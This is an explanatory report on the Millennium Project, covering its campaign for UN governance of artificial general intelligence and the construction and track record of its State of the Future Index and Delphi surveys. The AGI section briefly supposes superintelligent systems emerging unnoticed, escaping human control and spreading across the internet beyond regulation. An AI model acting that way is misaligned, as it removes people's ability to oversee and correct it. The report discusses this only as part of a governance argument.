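# The Millennium Project and its campaign for international governance of artificial general intelligence

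## What is the Millennium Project, and why did it turn to artificial general intelligence?

The Millennium Project is a non-profit network of futures researchers coordinated from Washington, D.C. It began in 1996 and publishes the *State of the Future* reports on the world's long-range prospects. Since the early 2020s, its chief executive, Jerome Glenn, has put much of its effort into how governments should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can handle unfamiliar problems of almost any kind at least as well as people can.

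Glenn and his colleagues want the United Nations to take the lead. Di Berardo's *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference* (2026) lists their current requests as a UN Framework Convention on AGI, a global system of safety certification, and a UN agency for AGI. A framework convention is a treaty in which states first agree on shared aims and procedures and leave detailed duties to later protocols. According to The Millennium Project's *Why AGI Should be A Top Priority for the World* (2025), in May 2025 Glenn was asking for the convention, the certification system, and a global observatory, but only a feasibility study for the agency. The difference may reflect a change of position, or the 2026 list may just be a shorter summary.

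Futures research, also called foresight, is the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures, usually to inform decisions rather than to make a single prediction. Its practitioners survey experts, write scenarios and ask which actions would make a good outcome more likely. The five AGI scenarios that the Project published in 2026 are therefore not a forecast that one of the five will come true.

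### From a study to a network

The idea goes back to 1988. Theodore Gordon, an American engineer turned forecaster, ran a consultancy called the Futures Group, which had outlined a worldwide study of the future that would finish at the millennium. Gordon and the company asked Glenn to persuade the United Nations University, the UN's research institution, to lead it. In *A great gentle Giant has left us*, Glenn (2024) recalls that he agreed but wanted a permanent system for futures research instead of one more study. The university disliked working with a for-profit company, so Glenn brought in the Smithsonian Institution as a counterweight.

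The Millennium Project took most of a decade to prepare. Between 1992 and 1995, more than 200 futurists and scholars from about 50 countries took part in a feasibility study, according to the project's history. The US Environmental Protection Agency paid for the first stage, in which the organisers found and connected futurists around the world and tested their design on population and environmental questions. The UN Development Programme paid for the second stage, on research methods and the long-range problems of Africa. UNESCO paid for the last stage, which the UN University's economics institute in Helsinki oversaw. Glenn and Gordon wrote up the results in 1995.

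The Project formally opened the next year under the American Council for the United Nations University, a support body in Washington. It moved to the World Federation of United Nations Associations in 2007 and, according to its own timeline, became an independent charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code in 2009. It therefore has old ties to the UN but is a private organisation, and no government has to respond to its recommendations.

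Gordon supplied much of the Project's method. He managed the third stage of the Saturn moon rocket before he took up forecasting, then helped start the Institute for the Future in 1968 and founded the Futures Group in 1971. Cleghorn (2024), in *Remembering Ted Gordon*, credits him as co-author of the first large-scale Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Glenn lists the Real-Time Delphi, an online version without separate rounds, among Gordon's contributions, and the Project later used it for its AGI survey. Gordon was still working on the analysis of that survey when he died on 30 January 2024, aged 93.

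Glenn came from the same small circle. In 1972 he invented the Futures Wheel, a diagram for tracing the knock-on effects of an event, according to his biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page. He was executive director of the American Council from 1988 to 2007, according to Financial Sense. He has directed the Project since it opened and is now its chief executive and the acting chair of its board. He is also responsible for much of the campaign's writing, as lead author of the Project's AGI report and chair of the expert panel on AGI convened by a council of former UN General Assembly presidents.

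### Who does the work, and who chooses it

The network consists of Nodes, local groups of people and institutions that each take responsibility for a place or, occasionally, a topic, and pick their own chair. There were 72 Nodes in late 2026, according to The Millennium Project's *Current Activities*. The Millennium Project (2026) listed 62 beside a press release that August, including China, Iran, Israel, the Russian Federation, Silicon Valley, and Arts and Media. Three regional networks link Nodes in Europe, Ibero-America and South Asia. By the Project's count, more than 4,500 experts have taken part in its research since 1996.

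Node chairs answer the Project's surveys, find other experts to answer them, look for translators and publishers, and start joint projects. In return, The Millennium Project (2023) told them they could expect access to its methods, collaborators abroad, some prestige, and the income from selling its products in their own countries, but it did not list a salary. Activity is uneven. At the annual meeting in November 2025, about 20 Nodes gave or sent in reports on their year, according to The Millennium Project (2025). This unevenness matters for the AGI study because the Nodes help to choose the participants, and a Node with few contacts in AI will nominate few AI researchers.

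The Nodes help to select the Millennium Project's topics, and a Planning Committee made up largely of Node chairs meets once a year to compare work and discuss priorities. A board of seven sits above the committee. Three of its members, including Glenn, are also among the six staff that the Millennium Project names, and each regional network has an *ex officio* representative. The 2025 meeting ended before members could discuss the future of social organisation, so they left that topic to explore online. In early discussion, some had wanted to make sure that the topic would not replace the work on AGI governance. The current study touches on both subjects. *Deadline extended* (Di Berardo, 2026) describes it as a Real-Time Delphi on how AGI might strengthen or weaken "social coherence" by 2035, open to new participants until 31 December 2026.

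Sponsors have also influenced the Project, at least in what work it did. The Kuwait Oil Company was a sponsor in 2003–04, when the Project designed an early warning system for the company. The US Army's Environmental Policy Institute was a sponsor from 1996 to 2011, and in that time the Project produced many studies on environmental security, several of them about military requirements. The Millennium Project's *Current and Previous Sponsors* also lists firms (General Motors, Deloitte, Monsanto), foundations, ministries and UN bodies. Most of these sponsorships have ended. The main current sponsor is the Dubai Future Foundation, a government-backed body in the United Arab Emirates, whose support runs to 2027.

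The sums are very small for an organisation with a presence in so many countries. The Project's 2012 tax return shows revenue of $140,525, expenses of $326,819 and two employees, according to Siviq, a website that compiles charities' filings. Glenn was paid $50,000 that year. Two years earlier, the Project had taken in about $876,000 in gifts and fees. By 2019 its revenue had fallen to $24,880, nearly all of it from services, according to *Millennium Project Corporation*, a profile on Cause IQ, a similar website.

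For 2021 to 2023, the Project filed only the electronic postcard that US tax authorities accept from charities that normally receive no more than $50,000 a year. It began the AGI study with outside grants during those years. Either the grants were modest or some of the money went through other accounts, perhaps those of Nodes; the filings do not show which. A handful of staff, about two dozen interns a year and many unpaid experts produced the work.

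### The turn to AGI

Little in the Project's first 25 years suggested that it would turn to AGI. The Millennium Project's catalogue of past studies has 72 entries, from African scenarios in 1994 through energy, water, terrorism and the future of the arts. AGI first appears by name in 2022, at number 68. The closest earlier study is *Work/Technology 2050*, which used nine Real-Time Delphis and 30 national workshops between 2015 and 2019 to examine how automation would affect employment. The 2022 AGI entry was for a competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute and the Dubai Future Foundation then paid for the first phase of the AGI governance study.

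The study sorts AI into three kinds, defined in The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023). The examples come from Glenn's writing.

- **Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI)** has limited purposes. Software that prepares an income tax return is an example. The Project counted the AI of 2023 as ANI, generative AI included.
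- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code, and act autonomously on novel and complex problems, with strategies similar to or better than those of humans. Glenn's examples are hypothetical. Given the job of running a city's infrastructure, an AGI could search for information worldwide, take readings from sensors, telephone people and interview them, and rewrite its code to get better at the task.
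- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** is AGI that has become independent of people: it sets its own goals and acts beyond human understanding or control. In one of Glenn's imagined futures, AGIs built by rival countries, companies and criminal groups begin to interact online, an ASI emerges from the traffic without anyone noticing, and things start to happen that nobody can explain.

These categories are the Project's own, and other people draw the lines elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, for instance, grades the breadth of a system's abilities and its performance on separate scales. The Project's definition of AGI is also unusual in including the ability to edit code. Read literally, it excludes a system that outperforms people at every intellectual task but cannot alter its own program. The border between narrow and general AI was also unclear from the start. In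 *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Glenn put ChatGPT in a "gray area" between the two.

The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* argues for a separate convention because most existing AI governance deals with narrow systems and no agreed international framework exists for AGI. This argument depends heavily on AGI, the middle category, being distinct from narrow AI. If AI instead improves gradually, with no point at which it becomes a new kind of thing, extending the existing rules seems more natural than writing a new treaty, and drafters would have trouble defining what the treaty covered.

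### The lead-time argument

Glenn gave his fullest case for urgency in that same paper, written under contract to the European Commission and published in February 2023. An international treaty on AGI, and a system to enforce it, might take "ten, twenty, or more years" to create, and some experts thought AGI possible within ten to twenty years. Governments that wait for AGI before they start negotiating could have no rules in force for a decade or more after it arrives, so the work has to begin before AGI exists.

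This argument would apply to almost any new technology, and states have usually regulated those late without disaster. Glenn thinks AGI is different because of what he calls initial conditions: the values, limits and controls with which developers first build it. His examples include continuous auditing, an off-switch that the system cannot disable, and a log of changes to its neural network, like an aircraft's flight recorder. He thinks these conditions will determine, or at least influence, whether any later ASI is good for humanity. He also thinks that competing governments and companies will neglect them unless an agreement with enforcement powers holds everyone to the same standard. By 2025 he was warning that if regulation came at the usual pace, many forms of AGI and ASI might already have spread through the internet, beyond its reach.

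This is a claim about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The publisher's description of Glenn's (2025) book on AGI governance similarly states that AGI "left unbridled" could end human civilization.

The argument holds without a confident date for AGI if there is a fair chance that AGI will arrive before a treaty system can be built, starting early has few drawbacks, and mistakes in the first AGIs would be very hard to undo. Someone who expects developers to correct a deployed AGI much as they patch other software can accept both of Glenn's time estimates and still prefer to wait, since rules for a machine nobody has seen may turn out to be wrong. The Project put this worry to its experts. Two of the 22 questions in the first phase were whether some attempts at governance could be counterproductive and how a governance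 system can adapt to problems unknown when it was created.

Progress in AI has since used up most of the margin. In November 2025 Glenn put AGI at five to ten years away, according to The Millennium Project's *Jerome Glenn Publishes New Article on AGI Governance* (2025). In an interview recorded in July 2026 and summarised in Di Berardo's *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (2026), he saw signs of ASI already emerging. This is hard to reconcile with the study's definitions, in which ASI develops out of AGI, or with the Project's press release of the following month, which still refers to "today's narrow AI". In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the start of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia,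 said that AGI had arrived. Neither specified a test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no generally accepted one. But even on Glenn's shortest estimate of how long a treaty system would take to build, one that governments began today would not be ready until late 2036.

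## What do the State of the Future reports measure, and how well?

The Millennium Project asks governments to trust its judgement about the long run, and the *State of the Future* reports are the longest record of that judgement. The first appeared in 1997, and new editions came out yearly until about 2012, then less often. The 18th edition covered 2015–16, the 19th appeared in 2017, and *State of the Future 20.0* was released as a PDF in 2024. A 582-page printed version went on sale in May 2025, with an executive summary in 13 languages, according to The Millennium Project (2025).

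Each edition of *State of the Future* mostly summarizes other work. The Millennium Project says its staff drew on outside research reports, the views of hundreds of futurists and other experts, and 70 of its own studies for edition 20.0. More than 30 experts reviewed drafts of the chapter on global challenges, Node chairs added regional material, and over 50 interns supplied data. The other main chapters cover an index of progress, the governance of AGI, imagined futures for 2045, and UN reform.

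The facts in the reports vary in quality. In *State of the Future*, a review in the journal *Foresight*, Loveridge (2012) noted that the report relied heavily on websites and press coverage and seldom cited peer-reviewed papers, and he advised researchers to check its numbers before using them. In the launch slides for a later edition, *2015-16 State of the Future*, Rejeski, Bezold and Glenn (2015) stated that life expectancy had risen by ten years in the past 20, but their data table shows a rise of five years, from 66.4 to 71.5.

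Other reviewers were much more favorable. Halal (2013), who said he had taken part in the Project since its founding, wrote in *2012 State of the Future* that the 2012 edition ran to 10,000 pages, including the electronic part, and that its principal authors deserved the world's gratitude. After 2012 the Project moved its growing material to a website, the Global Futures Intelligence System. Calof and Smith (2018), in *State of the future V19 and the global futures system*, planned to recommend the system to their students and clients. Software and hosting faults later shut the system down permanently, and the Project is still looking for money to replace it.

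It is hard to know who reads the reports or what they do afterwards. Calof and Smith offered endorsements as evidence of impact, including those from former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and a former president of Chile, but endorsements do not show that the reports changed anyone's decisions. The Millennium Project's *ESIR proposes “Policy Acupuncture” and SOFI to navigate polycrisis* (2025) describes a European policy report that took up the Project's index, which is closer to evidence of use. The chair of the Project's Greek Node co-wrote the European report.

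### The 15 Global Challenges

Each edition is organised around 15 questions, such as how everyone can have enough clean water without conflict, or how ethical market economies can narrow the gap between rich and poor. According to the Millennium Project's *15 Global Challenges History*, the Project asked an international panel in 1996–97, through interviews and several Delphi rounds, for the most important issues facing humanity. The staff condensed the resulting 182 developments, and 131 actions to address them, into 15 issues. The next year's panel named opportunities, and the staff condensed 180 of them into another 15. A planning meeting in 1998 merged the two lists into 15 Challenges. The Project says that arriving at 15 each time was a coincidence.

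The number of challenges has not changed since, but the wording has. AI is in Challenge 6, which in 2015 was about how the "global convergence" of information and communications technologies could work for everyone. The current version, in The Millennium Project's *15 Global Challenges*, adds artificial intelligence, big data and cloud computing by name. Glenn was already worried about AGI in 2015, when the launch slides listed AGI evolving beyond human control among future dangers, along with asteroids and runaway nanotechnology. By edition 20.0, AGI had its own chapter, with the results of the first two phases of the AGI study.

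The Project holds that no Challenge is more important than another, and compares them to the organs of a body. This gives readers no way to tell which problems could end civilisation and which would only make life worse. Loveridge criticised the reports for stressing that the Challenges depend on one another while covering each one separately. He also thought almost all of them dated from the 1970s or earlier.

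### How the index is built

The State of the Future Index (SOFI) is an attempt to say in one number whether the outlook is improving. Theodore Gordon developed it in 2000–01. The fullest published account is by Gordon, Hughes and colleagues (2010), in *Producing state of the future indexes using the international futures model*, who built the index into a computer model of the world at the University of Denver. The calculation goes like this:

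1. **Choose indicators.** Experts propose measures of progress on the 15 Challenges. For the 2012 edition they suggested more than a hundred, according to Instituto de Globalización y Prospectiva's *The world is improving better than most pessimists* (2012), and the Project kept 28 that had at least 20 years of reliable data.
2. **Collect past data and fill the gaps.** The history should be twice as long as the forecast, so a ten-year forecast needs 20 years. Gaps can be large. In a trial with 24 variables and 30 countries, the main database held only 57% of the data points. The Project estimated the rest by interpolation, by fitting curves, and by borrowing patterns from similar countries.
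3. **Ask experts for values.** A panel, in recent years a Real-Time Delphi, gives each indicator a weight for its importance, and estimates the best and worst values it could plausibly take in ten years. If the data or the forecast goes beyond the panel's range, the more extreme figure replaces the panel's.
4. **Project each indicator.** The analysts fit a curve to the past and extend it.
5. **Adjust for possible events.** In Trend Impact Analysis, experts name developments that could bend a curve, and estimate how likely each is over time and how much it would matter. A computer then runs the forecast many times with random draws, which turns the single line into a range. This step is optional.
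6. **Scale and combine.** Each value becomes a score between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The analysts multiply the scores by their weights, add them up, and divide by the total for a reference year.

In symbols, if $x_{i,t}$ is the value of indicator $i$ in year $t$ and $w_i$ is its weight, then

$$S_t=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{x_{i,t}-\text{worst}_i}{\text{best}_i-\text{worst}_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{SOFI}_t=\frac{S_t}{S_{\text{reference year}}}$$

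Gordon and colleagues call $S_t$ the systemic SOFI. It measures how close a country is to the best values, while SOFI measures only how far the country has moved since the reference year. Poor countries tend to have higher SOFIs because they have more room to improve. Nigeria had the steepest projected rise, 33% between 2005 and 2020, but its systemic score would still have been well below Germany's.

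The paper illustrates the method with two indicators, life expectancy and income per person, in an imaginary country. The third row below, the number of armed conflicts, was invented for this report to show an indicator that gets worse.

| Indicator | Worst | Best | 2005 | 2020 | Score 2005 | Score 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 75 | 83 | 77 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
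| Income per person ($) | 7,000 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 9,000 | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| Armed conflicts | 60 | 20 | 30 | 55 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

Gordon and colleagues give life expectancy a weight of 0.8 and income a weight of 0.9. With only those two variables, the total rises from 0.65 in 2005 to 1.10 in 2020. SOFI is therefore 1.10 ÷ 0.65, or 1.69, so the outlook seems to have improved by 69%.

Adding the conflicts with a weight of 0.60 brings the totals to 1.10 and 1.175, and SOFI falls to 1.07, still a modest improvement. With a weight of 0.86, the totals are 1.295 and 1.208, and SOFI is 0.93, which means the outlook has got worse. The result changes from improvement to decline at a weight of 0.72. All three weights are within the range the paper uses, which on a ten-point scale runs from 5.97 for the HIV infection rate to 8.63 for spending on research and development.

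The best and worst values matter just as much as the weights, though they attract less attention. If the weight stays at 0.86 but the panel thinks the plausible worst is 100 conflicts, not 60, the same rise from 30 to 55 covers a smaller part of the scale. SOFI then goes back up to 1.13, which reverses the verdict again.

### What the latest edition found

The Millennium Project's *State of the Future Index* lists the 29 variables in the current index, which extends to 2035. Five are economic, six concern health, seven concern the environment, and the other 11 cover social and political matters such as corruption, refugees and internet use. According to The Millennium Project's *State of the Future 20.0*, the human condition will be better in 2035 than today if the trends continue. People are healthier, richer, better educated and better connected, and they live longer. These gains have come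 with a damaged environment, more global warming, and what the summary calls "obscene concentrations of wealth".

The 2017 edition gives a fuller breakdown, which Calof and Smith reproduce. Its 29 variables were nearly the same as the present ones. Eighteen were improving, including poverty, infant mortality, literacy, undernourishment, energy efficiency and the share of women in parliaments. The other 11 were getting worse or making no progress: greenhouse gas concentrations, fresh water, forests, biocapacity (the land and sea available to supply people's needs), research spending, social unrest, unemployment, inequality, terrorism, wars and corruption. The Project expected the index's rate of improvement, presumably per year, to fall from 3.14% in 1990–2017 to 1.14% in the coming decade, and attributed most of the slowdown to the weak recovery from the 2008 financial crisis.

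COVID-19 later lowered the outlook again. The Project's newer index is visibly lower than the one it had computed to 2030 from pre-pandemic data, over the same years and with the same 29 variables. Because the curves extend past data, a shock affects them once it appears in the data. By then the Project had included new and re-emerging diseases among its Challenges for two decades, but a concern in one chapter does not change the baseline in another unless someone adds it using Trend Impact Analysis.

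None of the 29 variables measures AI either, and the rule about 20 years of data makes it difficult to add one that does. The Project describes the 2035 baseline as a set of best-fit curves, so the headline result does not allow for AGI arriving. Yet the executive summary that reports this result also says that AGI could arrive within the decade, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that building it before working out how to govern it would be a fatal mistake for civilisation. A reader who believes the chapter on AGI therefore has little reason to rely on the index.

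### What can one number hold?

SOFI is a sum, so a gain in one indicator can offset a loss in another. More internet users can make up for less forest, for example. In the algorithm that Gordon and colleagues print, each of the 20 indicators carries between 4% and 6% of the total weight. If one fell from the best value on its scale to the worst, the total would lose at most 6% of its maximum. Ordinary progress in the other 19 could therefore mask a famine or a collapse of political freedom. Multiplying the scores together would avoid this, because a score near zero would pull down the whole index, but it would also make the index very sensitive to the panel's choice of worst case.

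A nuclear war would damage many indicators at once and lower the index sharply, but only after it happened. A 5% chance of such a war in the next decade doesn't change a fitted curve.

The weights reflect the experts' values. In the 2010 paper, research spending (8.63) counts for more than infant mortality (7.01) or life expectancy (7.14), and many people would reverse that order. Loveridge objected to reporting such opinions to two decimal places when respondents had only marked a scale from 1 to 10. Deciding whether a rise in an indicator is good or bad is also a value judgement. The Project has counted rising health expenditure as progress, although a sicker or more wasteful country may also spend more. It has counted slower population growth as progress too, though Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that South Korea, whose population is shrinking, might disagree. If the 2035 index keeps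 that convention, it counts the dip in population growth during the pandemic as progress.

A smaller problem is that the printed algorithm appears to run two of the 20 scales backwards, giving higher scores to countries with more corruption and faster population growth, contrary to the paper's table of best and worst values. This may be a misprint that was not in the model itself.

The Project concedes most of the general criticism. It warns on its index page that the calculation involves many subjective decisions, that the graph looks more precise than it is, and that adding variables together hides losses behind gains and masks differences between regions. It defends SOFI as a way to compare policies. An analyst calculates the index with and without a policy to see whether, for example, a measure meant to reduce corruption does harm elsewhere. Gordon and colleagues also point out that simpler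 indexes have omissions of their own. The UN's Human Development Index gives equal weight to income, education and life expectancy but leaves out the environment, corruption and freedom. In 2007 the Project experimented with splitting SOFI into six parts, including security, health and wealth, so that readers could see where the losses were.

This is a fair defence of the index as a tool for asking "what if?". It is a weaker defence of the claim newspapers repeat, that humanity is winning more than it is losing, because that claim compares no policies. The reports nearly always add that the losses could be very serious. That qualification is probably more important than the claim itself, and it comes from the authors' judgement because the formula could not produce it.

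### Have the projections come true?

No one appears to have published a systematic check of the *State of the Future* projections against later events. Futurists do sometimes review old forecasts. For example, *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) revisited 83 assumptions about 2025 that one team had thought highly probable in the 1990s. The Project's page says that SOFI "is not a projection" and only helps to identify possible trajectories, which makes it awkward to score. But the same page refers to "the global forecast", and Gordon and colleagues presented SOFI as one of the few indexes that look ahead. As the Project says, comparing successive versions of the whole index would mislead because the variables change, but the individual curves can still be checked.

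The 2015 launch slides gave projected values for 2025, and the summary of edition 20.0 has recent figures for three of the same indicators.

| Indicator | 2015 | Projected for 2025 | Figure in edition 20.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 71.5 | 73.5 | a little over 73 |
| Adult literacy (%) | 86.1 | 90.8 | 88 |
| Internet users (% of people) | 45.7 | 90.1 | about 68 |

The internet figure is calculated from the summary's count of nearly 5.5 billion users in April 2024 and a world population of just over 8 billion. All three projections got the direction right. Life expectancy was close, but internet use had grown by only about half as much as the curve implied, with a year to go. Slow-moving indicators are easy to project, and extending past trends in a straight line would have worked about as well for the first two.

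The terrorism forecast looks badly wrong. The slides projected that incidents would rise from 11,792 in 2015 to 30,367 in 2025. Edition 20.0 reports deaths instead of incidents, and cautions that definitions vary, but it puts deaths in 2023 at 23% below their 2015 peak. That is hard to reconcile with a near tripling of attacks. The error also affected the whole index, since the 2017 report listed terrorism among the variables with a large effect on it and said the outlook would be considerably better if terrorism could be contained.

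In the 2010 paper, the Denver model projected that only three of about 180 countries would decline between 2005 and 2020: Brunei, Comoros and Tonga. It projected improvements of 3% for Syria, 7% for Libya and Venezuela, and 10% for Yemen. Civil war broke out in Syria and Libya within months of the paper's acceptance and in Yemen a few years later, and Venezuela's economy collapsed. These projections were made without Trend Impact Analysis, so they don't show how well the Project's expert panels forecast. But Gordon and colleagues also say that every global SOFI up to then had the same general shape, with strong growth in the recent past and slower growth to come, and Loveridge had warned that "indexes that climb forever upwards need careful examination".

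Three indicators and a handful of countries are too few to settle how good the reports are. The Project could do a much better test by comparing its 28 projections for 2025 with what happened, now that the year is over.

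## How does a Delphi study work, and how far can its results be trusted?

Expert panels supplied the weights in the State of the Future Index, the first lists of Global Challenges, and the ratings in the 2023 survey on AGI, each time through some version of the Delphi method. According to The Millennium Project's *Theodore J. Gordon*, Gordon helped bring the online version of Delphi into essentially all of the Project's foresight and policy studies. The reliability of much of what the Project publishes therefore depends on how reliable Delphi is.

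### The method from RAND

RAND, a research institute in California, developed Delphi for its studies of future military technology. It wanted the knowledge of experts without the drawbacks of a meeting. *The Delphi Method* (2016), Gordon's chapter in the Project's methods handbook, explains that the loudest person in a room may win the argument and that people dislike backing down in front of colleagues.

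Olaf Helmer, Nicholas Rescher, Norman Dalkey and others at RAND developed a procedure to avoid both problems. Experts answer anonymously and revise their answers over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers report the group's view as a median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and an interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. They also pass on the reasons for the extreme answers, rewritten so that a forceful style does not influence the other experts.

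Gordon illustrates the method with a study of when people will land on Mars. In round one, each expert gives a date. In round two, the experts see the range of dates, and those who gave the earliest and latest reconsider and explain their reasons. One expert might expect a late landing because robots can do everything people could do on Mars, so nobody will pay to send people. In round three, everyone sees the new median and these reasons, which they may try to refute, for example by arguing that only people could build habitats. In round four, the experts can revise their dates one last time.

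A round takes about three weeks, and most panels have 15 to 35 members. Gordon warns that a panel's results do not predict how a larger population, or even another Delphi panel, would answer.

### The 1964 forecast

The first large test was Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. RAND employed 35 of the 82 and used another seven as consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 members answered each one.

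The organisers first asked the science panel to name inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. They condensed the replies into 49 items. The panellists then estimated the probability that each item would happen in each of several periods, and the organisers used these estimates to work out the year by which each panellist gave the item a 50% chance of happening.

For one item, chemical control over heredity, the median predicted date was 1993, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033. The organisers then narrowed the wording to the correction of hereditary defects and asked people with unusually early or late dates to explain them. The median moved to 2000 and the range shrank to 1989–2015. Dissenters objected that doctors would have to intervene during embryonic development, when they could not reach the foetus. After the panel read this objection,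 the median stayed at 2000 and the range shrank to 1990–2010.

Across the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the final range was usually about five-eighths as wide as the original. They cautioned that they had dropped some questions on which the panel was badly split, so nobody knows whether those answers would have converged too.

The forecasts had mixed success. Gordon later listed 13 that he considered on target, including organ transplants, synthetic proteins and centralised data banks, and five big misses. Bauman (2020) also found many successes in a review for RAND, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* But both mainly checked whether the predicted developments had happened at all. The panels had also predicted when they would happen, and those dates look less accurate.

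| Development | Median year (middle half of answers) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effective, cheap oral contraceptives | 1970 (1970–1983) | On sale in the US since 1960 |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | Gradual improvement, with no clear date |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 (1980–2000) | Missed |
| Limited control of the weather | 1990 (1987–2000) | Missed |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | Missed |

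Gordon counts automatic translation as a success, but the 1964 chart places it between items dated 1971 and 1975, decades before translation software was good enough for everyday use. The panels also expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and a landing on Mars by 2000. They forecast a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000, about a billion too low.

Some of the forecasts cannot be marked right or wrong. In the last round, the war panel's median estimate of the chance of a major war within 25 years was 20%. No such war occurred, but that outcome would also have been more likely than not if the true chance had been 2% or 40%. Many forecasts are needed to check whether probability estimates are accurate, and here there was only one.

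### What Real-Time Delphi changes

Running four rounds two months apart is slow, and participants lose interest. Gordon and Pease's 2006 paper *RT Delphi* described the online version as a faster alternative.

Participants fill in a single online questionnaire, which has space under each question for a number and the reasons behind it. When a participant submits an answer, the server recalculates the group's average or median and displays it with the reasons others have given. Until the deadline, participants can return at any time, see the group's latest figures beside their own earlier answers, and change those answers. After the deadline, the organisers analyse the final answers.

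Gordon shows one possible display, in which 60 people have answered, with an average of 46.58 and a standard deviation of 21.5. It divides the answers into five equal bands: 14 people are between 10 and 28, 18 between 28 and 46, 13 between 46 and 64, 13 between 64 and 82, and two above 82. The bands are more useful than the average because they show at a glance that the group does not agree. In the same chapter, Gordon advises organisers to report the median instead of the average, since one extreme answer can change an average a lot.

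Systems differ in when they show participants the group's answers. *Real-Time Delphi*, from the German futures institute IZT, describes a system in which participants can read each other's answers from the start. Other systems show nothing until the participant has answered. The Millennium Project says it has used three platforms and now runs only one, 4CF HalnyX 2.0, which its makers designed in close cooperation with the Project.

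### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose five people estimate what percentage of new cars in a country will be electric in ten years. Their answers are 20, 30, 40, 70 and 80. The median is 40, and the middle half of the answers, taken here as the second to the fourth, runs from 30 to 70. Ann, who said 20, writes that the country has too few charging points. Eve, who said 80, writes that the government is about to ban petrol cars. Everyone reads both reasons, and Ann and Eve revise their estimates. The table shows two possible results.

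| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 40 | 30–70 |
| Both drift towards the median | 35 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 35–50 |
| Eve's reason persuades Ann | 50 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40–60 |

In the second row, the middle half narrows from 40 points to 15 but the median stays the same, as it always does when people move towards it without crossing it. The extra agreement makes the group's forecast look more certain without changing its accuracy.

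In the third row, Ann crosses the median, which rises to 50, and the middle half narrows to 20 points. If the true figure turns out to be 75, the group's error has fallen from 35 points to 25, but if it is 35, the error has grown from 5 points to 15. The spread is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the error fell or grew.

In 1964, the organisers first asked the automation panel about machine intelligence in loose terms, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of answers ran from 1985 to 2025. After they added a note that "comprehend" meant only the ability to answer printed questions, some with diagrams, the median moved to 1990 and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000. No machine met the description by 2000.

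The range measures how far the experts disagree with one another, so a narrow range may reflect a mistake they all share. If half of them choose dates between 1984 and 2000, that does not mean the event has a 50% chance of happening in those years.

### What the tests found

The harshest criticism came from within RAND, in *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a report for the US Air Force. Sackman drew on about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by the standards psychologists set for questionnaires and experiments. He found vague questions, snap judgements on complex issues, no consistent definition of an expert, and hardly any checks against outcomes. He thought the supposed consensus was often "manipulated group suggestion", and cited considerable evidence that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable results. He advised companies and governments to stop using the method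 until somebody had validated it. Helmer replied angrily, and in 1975 a journal devoted a whole issue to the dispute.

Some of Sackman's complaints seem misplaced. An opinion poll needs a representative sample, but a Delphi panel is supposed to consist of unusually well-informed people. He also did not compare Delphi with other forecasting methods, and he acknowledged that he had suggested, not proved, that most of its results were unreliable. His complaint that hardly anyone had checked the forecasts against events is much harder to answer.

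In 1968 RAND tested the method in ten experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 general-knowledge questions. Face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate more often than not. Dalkey and Brown, also at RAND, reported that Delphi-style procedures had shown distinct advantages over less formal ones. They added that most of the experiments used facts the organisers could look up in an almanac, and that the few on forecasts were usually short-range. This limits what the experiments show about long-range forecasts, such as those for 2035, because participants can't draw on a partial memory of the answer as they might for the length of a river.

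Later reviewers disagreed. Fred Woudenberg's 1991 review, as Gordon summarises it, found Delphi no more accurate than other methods and attributed the consensus to pressure on people with extreme opinions. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, were kinder. They counted studies that had compared Delphi with other procedures:

- Against the combined answers of people who had not interacted at all, Delphi did better in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties.
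- Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties.
- Against other structured group procedures, it had no consistent advantage.

The 12–2 count is fairly strong evidence. If Delphi made no difference and each study with a winner were a coin toss, a score of 12–2 or better would come up about once in 155 tries. A score of 5–1 or better would come up about once in nine, so the comparison with discussion groups is much weaker evidence. Neither count measures how large the improvement was.

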